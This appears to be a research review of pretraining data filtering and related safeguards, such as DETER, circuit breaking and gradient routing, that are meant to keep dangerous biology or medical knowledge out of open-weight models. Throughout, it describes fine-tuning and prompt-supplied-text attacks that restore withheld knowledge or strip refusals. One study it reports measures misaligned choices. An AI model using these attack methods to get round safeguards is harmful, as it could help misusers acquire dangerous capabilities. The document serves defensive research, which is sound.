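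At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train that model from scratch, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But the compute figure is based on training steps and leaves out the predictions the teacher makes during distillation. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the compute for each step, which would bring the total to between 80% and 107%. UNDO also starts from a model that has already been trained, so for a new model, filtering first takes less compute overall.

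The method has worked less well on a model of more realistic size. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, with α at 0.25. It slowed relearning on both the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP but lowered MMLU accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. With α at 0.6, as in some of the smaller experiments, MMLU accuracy after repair was only 25%, the same as guessing.

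The researchers suspect that they didn't distil for long enough. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, whereas the small models with that level of damage needed 20% to 35% of theirs. A run took about 7 hours on one H200, or $35 at the rate assumed earlier, but a proper repair would cost a developer far more.

### What a filtered model already knows

Filtering medicine out of pretraining still leaves a model with knowledge of English, chemistry and a good deal of biology, and an attacker can build on all of it. Filtered models therefore don't fit the explanation often given, which contrasts a model that has hidden knowledge with a model that has none.

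When the 500 pictures left out of training were typical aeroplanes instead of unusual ones, Siddiqui's image classifier still classified nearly all of them correctly. It had learned what it needed from the other pictures, so leaving these out achieved almost nothing. A language model may similarly learn what it needs about a narrow topic from the rest of a science it has otherwise learned well, which would help explain why filtering out niche topics has given less durable protection than filtering out whole fields.

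Fine-tuning the retrained network on some of the unusual pictures, however, didn't help it with the rest when the pictures came from all ten classes. Knowledge of this kind has to be taught piece by piece, as assumed in the explanation.

For text models, the one direct test suggests that knowledge of related subjects helps an attacker only a little. When Shilov and colleagues removed those subjects along with biology, their attack took 8% longer, although a larger model might make better use of such knowledge.

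Some signs of hidden knowledge in filtered models are misleading. Rathi and Radford found that a linear probe could distinguish medical words from others almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. But the small filtered models they tested were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models were separating words they had trained on from words they hadn't, which requires no medical knowledge.

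Filters also miss some material, and models can learn from it. Rathi and Radford recount that researchers got basic French out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, although its training documents were in English and contained only occasional scraps of French. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their own filter's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. An attacker may therefore be strengthening faint knowledge in a filtered model as well as adding new knowledge. If that faint knowledge behaved like suppressed knowledge, the model's loss should drop sharply at the start of an attack, but in Rathi and Radford's tests it fell gradually.

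The hardest result to explain is that Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered model caught up with its baseline after only about 100,000 tokens. That is roughly 75,000 words, far too few to teach a model most of medicine. Either the filter had left much of the subject in place, in which case the result is weak evidence about knowledge that is truly absent, or the model caught up mainly by learning the style of the papers and hadn't recovered the knowledge. Both possibilities are compatible with the explanation, but they mean that a filtered model can pass a common test of recovery almost as easily as an unlearned one.

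### What would refute the explanation

This explanation correctly predicts several results. Unlearned models recover the lost knowledge after training on harmless text or on a fraction of the forgotten facts, while filtered models mostly don't. Models with matching outputs can relearn at very different speeds. Unlearning methods that damage the old weights more tend to resist relearning for longer.

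The size of filtering's advantage depends on how much the attacker has to teach the model, so this explanation can't predict it. The explanation also allows that some unlearning methods could succeed. Xiao and colleagues' best methods resisted a small attack with almost no loss of general ability, so a change made after pretraining may not always be shallow.

If researchers call a change thin whenever fine-tuning reverses it, the explanation is circular and no result can count against it. They need to measure thinness before the attack, and the available measures may disagree. For example, Xiao's most resistant model might be as close to its original weights as a model treated with RMU. That would count against distance as the reason for resistance, but not against the account based on dominant components.

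A stronger test would repeat Lee's first experiment with the 6.9-billion-parameter models from O'Brien and colleagues, which are public. Researchers could train the unfiltered model to copy the strongly filtered one until their outputs matched on both biology and other text, then fine-tune both on the same biology papers. They would need to test both models on the usual questions and on facts that those papers don't contain. If the explanation is right, the copy should recover much faster, including on the facts missing from the papers. If it recovered as slowly as the filtered model, the explanation would be wrong, at least for models of that size.

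This test doesn't require another full pretraining run unless it adds a student that starts from random weights. That run would cost roughly $62,500 by the earlier estimate, plus the cost of running the teacher.

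## Does it matter at which stage of training the data is left out?

Most filtering experiments withhold the dangerous text throughout training. Filtering only the final phase would take much less compute, because a developer could start from an existing model instead of repeating the rest of pretraining. But it would probably lose most of the benefit, since a model that has already learned a subject doesn't forget it just because later training data leaves it out. No study has tested this directly by attacking a large model whose data was filtered only in the final phase.

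### Why the stage could matter

Developers concentrate specialist text in the final phase, annealing. In O'Brien and colleagues' recipe, annealing accounted for 9% of the training tokens but included 11.45 billion tokens of scientific papers. The learning rate also goes back up at the start of annealing, so each step changes the model more than the steps just before it did. Models also tend to retain recent training data better than older data.

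Early training matters because it forms the internal features that all later learning builds on. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that such timing effects may resemble critical periods in vision, when missing input early in life causes lasting deficits.

Pretraining, the long first phase, also has far more text than annealing. If the documents that O'Brien's list of technical terms flagged were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens in pretraining and 4.7 billion in annealing.

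### Filtering the two phases differently

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with four combinations of filters. In each phase, they used either the list alone or the list followed by the classifier that checks flagged documents. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives scores for all four, and for three models before annealing.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Stricter multiple choice | Cloze |
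|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before annealing | 38.3% | 36.1% |
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| List only | Before annealing | 33.3% | 25.7% |
| List only | List only | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| List only | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| List and classifier | Before annealing | 33.5% | 24.7% |
| List and classifier | List only | 36.8% | 25.2% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |

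On the cloze test, the unfiltered model had reached 36.1% before annealing began, and annealing added almost nothing. The model had therefore learned from ordinary web pages nearly all the knowledge this test detects, even though the annealing data was much richer in science. Its multiple-choice score rose by almost 5 points during annealing, but some of that rise probably came from practice with the format, since the annealing data contained many multiple-choice questions and the filtered models also gained between 1 and 3 points.

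A developer who filtered only the annealing data would have started from that model, which already scored 36.1% on the cloze test. Unless annealing made the model forget what it had learned, the filter would have made little difference.

The four filtered combinations score too close together to rank. Their multiple-choice scores lie within 3 points of each other and their cloze scores within 2.5, while the standard error of a single score is about 1.6 points for multiple choice and 1.3 for cloze. Similar scores are expected, because all four combinations filter both phases, and the classifier mainly restores documents that the list flagged by mistake. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how strict a filter has to be than about when to apply it.

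O'Brien and colleagues attacked two filtered models. Both used only the list to filter pretraining data, but one added the classifier in annealing, which let some flagged documents back in. Both models resisted the attacks, so letting those documents in did not ruin the protection.

Leaving the annealing data unfiltered would be riskier. By the estimate above, the model would train on about 4.7 billion tokens of flagged text, 15 times as much as the attacker used. Even if fewer than half of those documents were relevant, the developer would still train the model on more text about the withheld subject than the attacker did.

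### Starting the filter late

Rathi and Radford trained series of models with up to 521 million parameters and varied when they began loss masking, the kind of filtering in which the model still reads medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Delaying the filter by 40% of training made it about ten times less effective, as measured by compute slowdown. They conclude that filtering only towards the end is far worse than filtering throughout.

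The amount of medical text a model sees before filtering begins explains much of this. A model that trains on medical text for the first 40% of a run sees 40% as much of it as the baseline. If it forgets nothing, it should predict medical text at least as well as the baseline did at that point, which limits the slowdown to roughly 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. A filter that could have produced a slowdown of 25 if applied from the start would lose nine-tenths of its effect. Forgetting could raise the limit, but apparently not by enough to make up for filtering late.

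Rathi and Radford measured what the models knew before any attack, so it is unclear whether a late filter also loses nine-tenths of its resistance to fine-tuning. A model's ignorance before an attack often does not predict its resistance, as with RMU. Their models also trained on the same mixture of web pages throughout. A model that sees most of its specialist text during annealing would have less to learn before a late filter began, so delaying the filter might weaken it less.

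Based on this result, Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could filter the data from the start, release that model to the public, and then train the missing material back into a copy for trusted users without repeating the whole training run. This may well work, but they tested the opposite order, in which models were trained on medical text first and the text was filtered out later.

### Safe behaviour follows a different pattern

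The most direct study of timing concerns how a model behaves rather than what it knows. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They used the rewritten pages, refusal conversations and tags that Maini and colleagues had developed. One model received this material from the start, one after 20% of training and one after 60%. The latter two trained only on text rated safe until then. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout, which amounts to plain filtering of harmful content.

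They tested each model with ordinary text generation and with SafeBeam, a procedure that drafts several continuations at once and discards those most likely to need an "unsafe" tag. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

| Test | Ordinary generation | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths problems | About 20% | 0% |
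| Against prompts optimised to break refusals | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. This fits the other evidence that a model has to be trained on some harmful requests to learn to decline them.

Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model benefits from learning general language first, so that safety training can build on stable concepts, but that SafeBeam depends on a strong link between the tag and unsafe text, which more training would reinforce. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, which complicates the comparison. They reply that more material did not consistently produce a safer model, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

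For open-weight models, the SafeBeam results matter little, because anyone running the model can generate text without SafeBeam. The fine-tuning result is more relevant, since it shows how well safe behaviour survives when a user fine-tunes the model without harmful intent. But Sam and colleagues did not fine-tune on harmful examples or test whether any of the models lacked dangerous knowledge.

Other work on behaviour finds that changing the data late in training can be enough. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a model using the data and design of O'Brien's unfiltered model, but added invented documents in which AI systems behave well. These made up about 1% of the text. The model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the baseline. Adding such documents only in the last 10% of training achieved most of the improvement.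 Filtering out discussion of AI in both phases instead lowered the figure only to 31%.

However, the late effects may not last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with the effects surviving later training in some studies but tending to disappear in others when a model learns to reason at length.

None of this makes late filtering of knowledge look more promising. Tice and colleagues got their late effect by adding text, and brief training on new text can teach a model a tendency. Filtering text only late in training can't remove facts the model has already learned.

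### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, also uses the documents that a filter removes. It trains a model normally on the remaining text, but regularly interrupts this with a step that lowers the probability the model gives to the removed documents.

The withheld subject was medicine. A classifier ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu by medical content, and the filter removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. On a test sample, this removed 99% of medical documents, although more than half of what it removed was not medical. The suppression steps used only the top 5%, where 94% of documents were medical.

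After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one suppression step:

θ ← Update(θ, ∇L_F(θ); c × η)

L_F = average of log p(x) over the removed medical text

Here θ is the model's weights, ∇L_F shows how L_F changes with them, and Update is one step of the training algorithm, which lowers L_F. η is the learning rate at that point in pretraining. c makes the suppression step larger than an ordinary one, and was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest.

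This method also uses gradient ascent, but the ordinary training steps between the suppression steps repair the general damage that suppression does. The suppression steps add about 2% to the computation.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until it predicted other PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

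| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone. Its advantage grew with every increase in size, while RMU's stayed roughly the same.

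Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the already filtered model, so the table doesn't compare unlearning with filtering. It shows that adding RMU made the filtered model slightly harder to attack (0.15 million against 0.10 million).

Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of timing better. They ran gradient ascent on the finished 521-million-parameter filtered model, using the same medical documents. This raised the fine-tuning required by 6%, while running it during pretraining raised it more than 13-fold. The two versions did similar damage to general performance. The later version protected general knowledge with an extra penalty instead of ordinary pretraining steps, but that difference doesn't obviously explain such a large gap.

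The training algorithm smooths its updates using running statistics from earlier steps, and it also matters whether ordinary training and suppression share those statistics. DETER keeps them separate. When Glarou and Jaggi shared them in a small model, the attack took no longer, even though the loss on medical text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. Nearly all of the extra medical loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing also raised the loss on biology, which they wanted to preserve, by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

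They tried six other suppression objectives on the smallest model, such as training it to imitate its own early predictions. Gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general performance. Suppression without a filter also helped, but gave a considerably worse balance.

### How much protection is that?

Both models caught up after very little fine-tuning. Each attack step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest filtered model needed two or three steps and the DETER model about 51. The ratio of 20 is imprecise because the filtered model took so few steps. Attacking the DETER model would cost about 4 cents, based on the rule of thumb for training computation and the prices used earlier.

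A model could match the baseline on PubMed text without recovering its medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before the attack, and 1.54 higher when it caught up on PubMed text. It had apparently learned how PubMed papers are written but very little medicine. This is strong evidence that the 100,000-token figure for document filtering greatly understates how many tokens it takes to restore medical knowledge.

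DETER looks less exceptional on the same test. When each model caught up on PubMed text, the DETER model was 2.32 worse than the baseline on medical questions and the token-filtered model was 2.34 worse. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models, up to 16 million tokens for the largest. By the end, the DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered ones, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. DETER's ninefold advantage over token filtering in the table above therefore seems to have more to do with PubMed text than with medical knowledge. Combining the two methods might work better than either alone, but Glarou and Jaggi have not tried it.

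Glarou and Jaggi experimented with one subject and pretrained each model only once. They tuned the attacker's learning rate for every model, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the resistance.

### When to start suppressing

Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began. When it began later, they spaced the suppression steps more closely to keep the number of steps the same. They also adjusted the strength of the steps so that general performance stayed similar. The table shows the fine-tuning required, as a multiple of the amount for filtering alone.

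| Parameters | From the start | After 20% of pretraining | After 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | Not tested | 16.0 |

Starting at 60% gave the most resistance at every size. The closer spacing doesn't explain this, because using the same spacing from the beginning in the smallest model gave a multiple of only 2.8. One possible reason is that ordinary training has less time to undo the effect of a later suppression step.

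A late start also did more harm to biology, the subject closest to medicine. At 521 million parameters, the loss on biology questions rose by 1.02 when suppression started 60% of the way through training, compared with 0.70 when it started at the beginning. The early start also did slightly less damage to general knowledge at that size, while keeping about 85% of the resistance. In the smallest model, the late start was slightly better for general knowledge. Early suppression therefore becomes more attractive as models grow, at least up to 521 million parameters. The start was not varied for the largest model.

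Glarou and Jaggi's explanation is that a model has to develop separate internal features for medicine before suppression can target them. Until then, suppressing medical text also damages features that other subjects need. If larger models develop separate medical features sooner, they can tolerate suppression earlier. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine the models' internal features to check this.

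Glarou and Jaggi filtered the text from the first step in all of these runs and delayed only the suppression, so the model had little chance to learn the subject before suppression began. Their results therefore don't contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that a late start made filtering much weaker, since a late filter lets the model learn the subject first.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure how each phase affects durability by training two more models, one with unfiltered pretraining and filtered annealing, and one with the reverse. O'Brien's team has published the annealing data and the filtered and unfiltered models from just before annealing, so nobody would have to repeat pretraining. Annealing used about one-eleventh of the tokens, so each new model would cost roughly $5,700 at $4 per H100-hour. The fine-tuning attacks would add little to that cost.

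The model filtered only in annealing should relearn the biology quickly under fine-tuning, because it would already have learned it from web pages. If it resisted fine-tuning nearly as long as a fully filtered model, developers could protect existing models at a fraction of the cost of pretraining again. The result for the model filtered only before annealing is harder to predict. It would show how much specialist text a developer can add at the end before the earlier filtering stops mattering, which also concerns any company that continues training a filtered model on its own scientific papers.

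## What can be added to filtering?

Filtering can keep a subject out of a model's weights throughout training, but it can't stop a user from pasting a paper on that subject into the prompt. The model can also still learn from relevant documents that the filter misses. Researchers have tried several additions to cover these gaps. Some help against particular attacks, but only DETER, which suppresses the subject during pretraining, has clearly made a filtered model much harder to fine-tune.

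### Dangerous information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their models could use text supplied in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers used in their fine-tuning attack and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. The model sees only the question in the closed-book version of the test, and also sees the abstract in the open-book version.

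The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well on the open-book version. Filtering had removed facts about biology, but the models could still find an answer in a passage, a skill they could learn from any subject.

The open-book test is easy, because the answer is always in one short abstract. Someone trying to cause harm would have to combine many sources, notice what they leave out and correct mistakes. A model with no background in the subject might do this badly even with the right papers in its prompt, so the result doesn't show that supplied text makes up for everything the filter removed.

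O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can search for a document could read it themselves, so the model may not help much. This argument is more convincing for an expert than for a novice, who might need the model to explain the document.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, and this weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for vetted users only. An open-weight developer can't restrict access this way because it can't control what users put in the prompt.

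### Adding circuit breaking

Circuit breaking disrupts a model's activations on text about the withheld subject, so it can interfere with the use of text in the prompt as well as stored knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their filtered models, with and without latent adversarial training. The resulting models resisted answering the biology questions correctly even when the prompt included the abstract.

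This protection may also hinder legitimate users. A microbiologist who asks for a summary of a harmless paper could get a poor one if the paper resembles the text used for circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues found little change on tests of general ability, but those tests don't measure how well a model summarises biology papers.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking also helped against two other attacks. In one, the attacker puts 16 solved biology questions in the prompt before the real one. Filtering alone resisted this less well than circuit breaking did, but the combined models resisted it. The combined models also resisted the attack on a model's activations better than models with filtering alone. Against fine-tuning, adding circuit breaking helped slightly at most.

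O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers and gave them the open-book test. None of the defences, including filtering with circuit breaking, withstood this combined attack.

The result makes sense because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, and filtering doesn't stop the model from using text it is given. The attacker may not need biology papers for the fine-tuning, since training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking in the unfiltered model. If the same happens in a filtered model, an attacker could fine-tune it briefly on harmless text and then paste in the papers they wanted it to use.

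### Training on false documents

O'Brien and colleagues had also hoped that their false biology papers would add to filtering's protection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two versions of the real papers. In the first, it replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that a non-expert wouldn't notice. An example in its instructions described the anthrax bacterium as cone-shaped and reproducing by budding. In the second, it kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the content with muddled high-school cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the annealing data.

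When fine-tuned on real papers, the models trained on false documents improved slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions than models with filtering alone. Against the other attacks, they did no better and sometimes did worse. The team found no convincing evidence that the false documents made filtering more durable.

They suspect that the false papers helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. They also point out that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the false claims were not consistent with one another. If one document gives a virus one false property and the next gives it another, the model has no stable belief to learn. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, so a better-designed collection might still work.

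A similar approach for harmful requests was largely ineffective against attacks. The team trained two of Maini and colleagues' models on answers that complied with the requests but gave incorrect instructions.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A filtered model may give a false answer to a question about the missing subject, as Rathi and Radford's models did when asked about botulism. A developer would usually prefer the model to decline, but research on toxic text suggests that this could be difficult, because a model may need to have seen harmful material to recognise it.

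Rathi and Radford tested this with their 1.8-billion-parameter models. They trained each one to refuse common health questions and to answer ordinary requests from a general dataset with the medical questions removed. They repeated the training three times for each model, then counted refusals on new questions of both kinds.

| Filtering method | Health questions | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
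| Token removal | Refused twice as often as the unfiltered model | No notable increase in refusals |
| Loss masking | Refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model | No notable increase in refusals |
| Document filtering | Refused slightly more often than ordinary requests | Refused almost as often as health questions |

The model with the least medical knowledge was the best at refusing medical questions. Rathi and Radford think the model could refuse whenever a question contained words it had never been trained to predict. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because insults are often made of ordinary words.

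The paper doesn't explain in detail why document filtering did so badly, but its explanation for token removal suggests a reason. Document filtering leaves in many medical words, so the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar words is less clear, and the model may learn to refuse too broadly.

This kind of refusal is also imprecise. Filtered models are poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make them refuse questions about only one of the two.

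Rathi and Radford did not test how well the refusals survived fine-tuning or whether the models refused when the answer was in the prompt. Fine-tuning easily removes refusals from ordinary models, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't do so here. An attacker who removed the refusals would still have a model that knew little medicine. Refusal training makes a filtered model more useful and predictable for ordinary users, but it probably adds little protection once an attacker has the weights.

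### Storing the knowledge where it can be deleted

Developers can also train on the dangerous text but confine what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, which they delete before release. This relies on gradient routing, a 2024 technique that uses the label on each piece of text to decide which weights that text can change. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to unwanted behaviour that a model learns when training rewards its results.

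Shilov and colleagues tested a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. In every layer of a model trained on English Wikipedia, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to each other, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. The weights in these parts are the reserved weights. Training treats text differently depending on its label.

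| Text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For biology text, the algorithm calculates the usual adjustment to every weight, then sets the adjustments outside the reserved part to zero. The step in the second row trains the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

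Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles. It took 350 steps, including about 92 million tokens of biology, to match the unfiltered baseline. The model trained with the strict filter, which also removed related subjects, took 350 steps too, while the one trained with the ordinary filter took 325 and the one treated with RMU took 50.

SGTM's small lead over the ordinary filter may not come from better removal. SGTM left the model slightly worse at other subjects, as if it had trained with 5% to 6% less computation. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared the SGTM model with filtered models that had stopped training early and were equally weak. In the later stages of the attack, the SGTM model relearned biology at about the same rate as one of those models with the ordinary filter. This suggests that SGTM is about as durable as filtering.

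Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer has a large core that is always on and a small module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + sum over modules i of mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

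When the model trains on a virology paper, only the core and the virology module are on. Training always updates the module, and in this experiment it also updated the core half the time. Updating the core lets it benefit from the papers but puts some of the sensitive knowledge where the developer can't delete it. Roland and colleagues varied how often the core was updated on withheld topics in small models of children's stories. After fine-tuning, the compute ratio on those topics ranged from 0.78 when the core was never updated to 0.97 when it always was. A ratio of 1 means full recovery. Never updating the core on these topics also made the model worse at ordinary stories, with a ratio of 0.90 instead of 0.97.

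The next table shows their main results for the story models, which had 26 million parameters. The attack ran for 75 steps on 128 passages from each withheld topic, or about 33,000 tokens. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on text from the forget domain.

| Method | Ordinary stories | Withheld topics before fine-tuning | Withheld topics after fine-tuning |
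|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.961 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| GRAM, modules deleted | 0.938 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.961 | 0.840 | 0.983 |

GRAM and filtering differ by less than the margin of error. A tiny attack removed nearly all of MaxEnt's effect.

Roland and colleagues used their larger attack on models with 800 million parameters, fine-tuning on about 0.5 million tokens per subject. They repeated this text up to 200 times and kept the best result. GRAM again resisted about as well as filtering, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. The attack used too little text to show how the methods would compare against someone who fine-tunes on thousands of papers. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

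If GRAM only matches filtering, its main advantage with accurate labels is that it needs fewer training runs. Anthropic explains that filtering produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities, so a developer would need separate runs to make a version with virology for a vetted laboratory and a version without it. One GRAM run can provide both. Its four modules allow 16 combinations. With all four on, the model kept its performance on the sensitive subjects, although it had never trained that way.

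An open-weight developer would have to delete the modules before release, not just switch them off, because anyone with the full weights could turn them back on. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module back on restores the capability to the baseline's level.

A simpler alternative to GRAM trains a model on filtered data and then adds a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. In tests at 800 million parameters, it resisted fine-tuning about as well as GRAM. A developer could publish the filtered model and keep the adapters for trusted users. However, performance generally fell when several adapters were on at once.

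### When the labels are incomplete

Gradient routing has a clearer advantage when the labels miss some of the sensitive text. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for 400-million-parameter models. The filtered model trained on the whole unlabelled half as ordinary text, including all its sensitive documents. GRAM trained the core and every module on that half.

| Method, with half the data labelled | General text | Withheld subjects |
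|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| GRAM, modules deleted | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The likely reason is an effect called absorption. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, much of the model's ability to predict virology text comes from that module, so training on unlabelled virology papers mostly changes it. Deleting the module then removes much of what the model learned from those papers.

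Shilov and colleagues found direct signs of this in small models trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the language to remove. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than unlabelled English text did. To measure how much Spanish ended up elsewhere, they asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

leakage = equivalent number of Spanish tokens ÷ number of unlabelled Spanish tokens

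With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. That is a leakage of about 0.007, whereas filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

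These results come from models that had not been fine-tuned, so they don't show that gradient routing resists an attack for longer when labels are missing. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss text that looks unusual, such as a sensitive passage in a long document on another subject, which a module might not absorb as well. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment is more realistic, because its labels came from an existing classifier and many articles on other subjects contained some biology. In that experiment, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter for the same level of general performance, but it resisted fine-tuning no longer than the strict filter did.

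Roland and colleagues also do not know whether instruction tuning, which is further training on conversations, would strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and the modules. This matters because most open-weight developers release instruction-tuned models.

### Does one attack defeat every layer?

Several safeguards protect a model much better than one if the attacker has to defeat each of them separately. With most additions to filtering, the attacker doesn't have to. A fine-tuning run long enough to teach a filtered model the missing biology would undo circuit breaking early on and would probably remove refusals too, so the attacker would need almost no extra effort. Similarly, Glarou and Jaggi found that RMU made a filtered model only slightly harder to attack.

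Circuit breaking forces an attacker who relies on text supplied in the prompt to fine-tune the model first. That may stop someone who only knows how to write prompts, but fine-tuning would take a skilled attacker little time. For a task where the right papers in the prompt are enough, filtering with circuit breaking is therefore about as strong as circuit breaking alone. Filtering adds more when the task requires background knowledge that the attacker can't easily fit into a prompt.

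Shilov and colleagues expect their removable modules to be as vulnerable as filtering to information in the prompt, because a model that lacks biology knowledge can still use what it is given to read. Using modules instead of filtering can help when some dangerous text goes unlabeled, but it doesn't add protection against fine-tuning beyond what filtering gives.

An attacker can get around a filter by fine-tuning the model or by supplying it with text, and both require finding relevant material. Fine-tuning may require less of it in the future. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) found that models needed less data to learn a withheld skill as they improved at everything else.

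## What does this mean for releasing model weights?

Developers can't take back published weights, so they have to decide before release whether a safeguard is strong enough. The answer depends on who might try to get around it. Filtering protects well against accidents and gives some protection against people who don't train models themselves, but there is no good evidence that it would stop a well-funded group.

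### Whom does filtering stop?

Some users disable a safeguard by accident when they fine-tune a model on their own harmless documents. The evidence for filtering is strongest in these cases. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, training filtered models on Wikipedia articles didn't change their biology scores, though training them on a microbiology company's documents might raise them.

Casual misusers download models from which someone else has removed the refusals, rather than doing any training themselves. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that removing refusals used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a researcher who asked one of these altered models how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. A model trained without virology data might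 have answered too, but probably with mistakes, as Rathi and Radford's filtered model did when asked about botulism.

Filtering should therefore help against casual misusers where refusal training fails. The evidence for this comes from test scores, though, not from studies of novices attempting a task. A casual misuser can also paste the missing papers into the prompt or switch to an open-weight model trained on unfiltered data.

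A skilled individual can fine-tune a model on one or two rented processors, and can undo most post-hoc safeguards in a few dozen training steps. O'Brien's $50 attack showed that filtering makes the job much harder, mainly because the attacker has to find the right text and train the model competently. Maiwald and colleagues note that some would-be attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

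A well-funded group can hire biologists, collect its own text and repeat an attack until it works. The published attacks on filtered models used far smaller budgets than such a group would have, so they can't show that filtering would stop it.

### Is computing or data the bottleneck?

People who doubt filtering point out that computing is cheap, so an attacker can spend more on fine-tuning than any budget a developer tests. If a filtered model withstands $50 of fine-tuning, for example, an attacker can spend $500. O'Brien and colleagues accept this but expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text. They cite the more than $200,000 that Li and colleagues spent on the WMDP datasets and tests.

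That figure is a poor estimate of an attacker's costs because it covers three subjects and includes paying experts to write and check exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the text alone might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Dangerous material could cost more than a harmless stand-in, since fewer people can recognise it and some of it may be unpublished. But the money has to be spent only once, because anyone can copy a finished collection. Researchers can already apply to download the biology papers that Li's team gathered.

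For protein models, where the data is free and already labelled, less than $80 of computing restored the performance lost to filtering. This supports the view that filtering depends on the removed data being scarce. It doesn't show that dangerous text is equally easy to get, because scientific papers aren't labelled by how useful they would be for a weapon.

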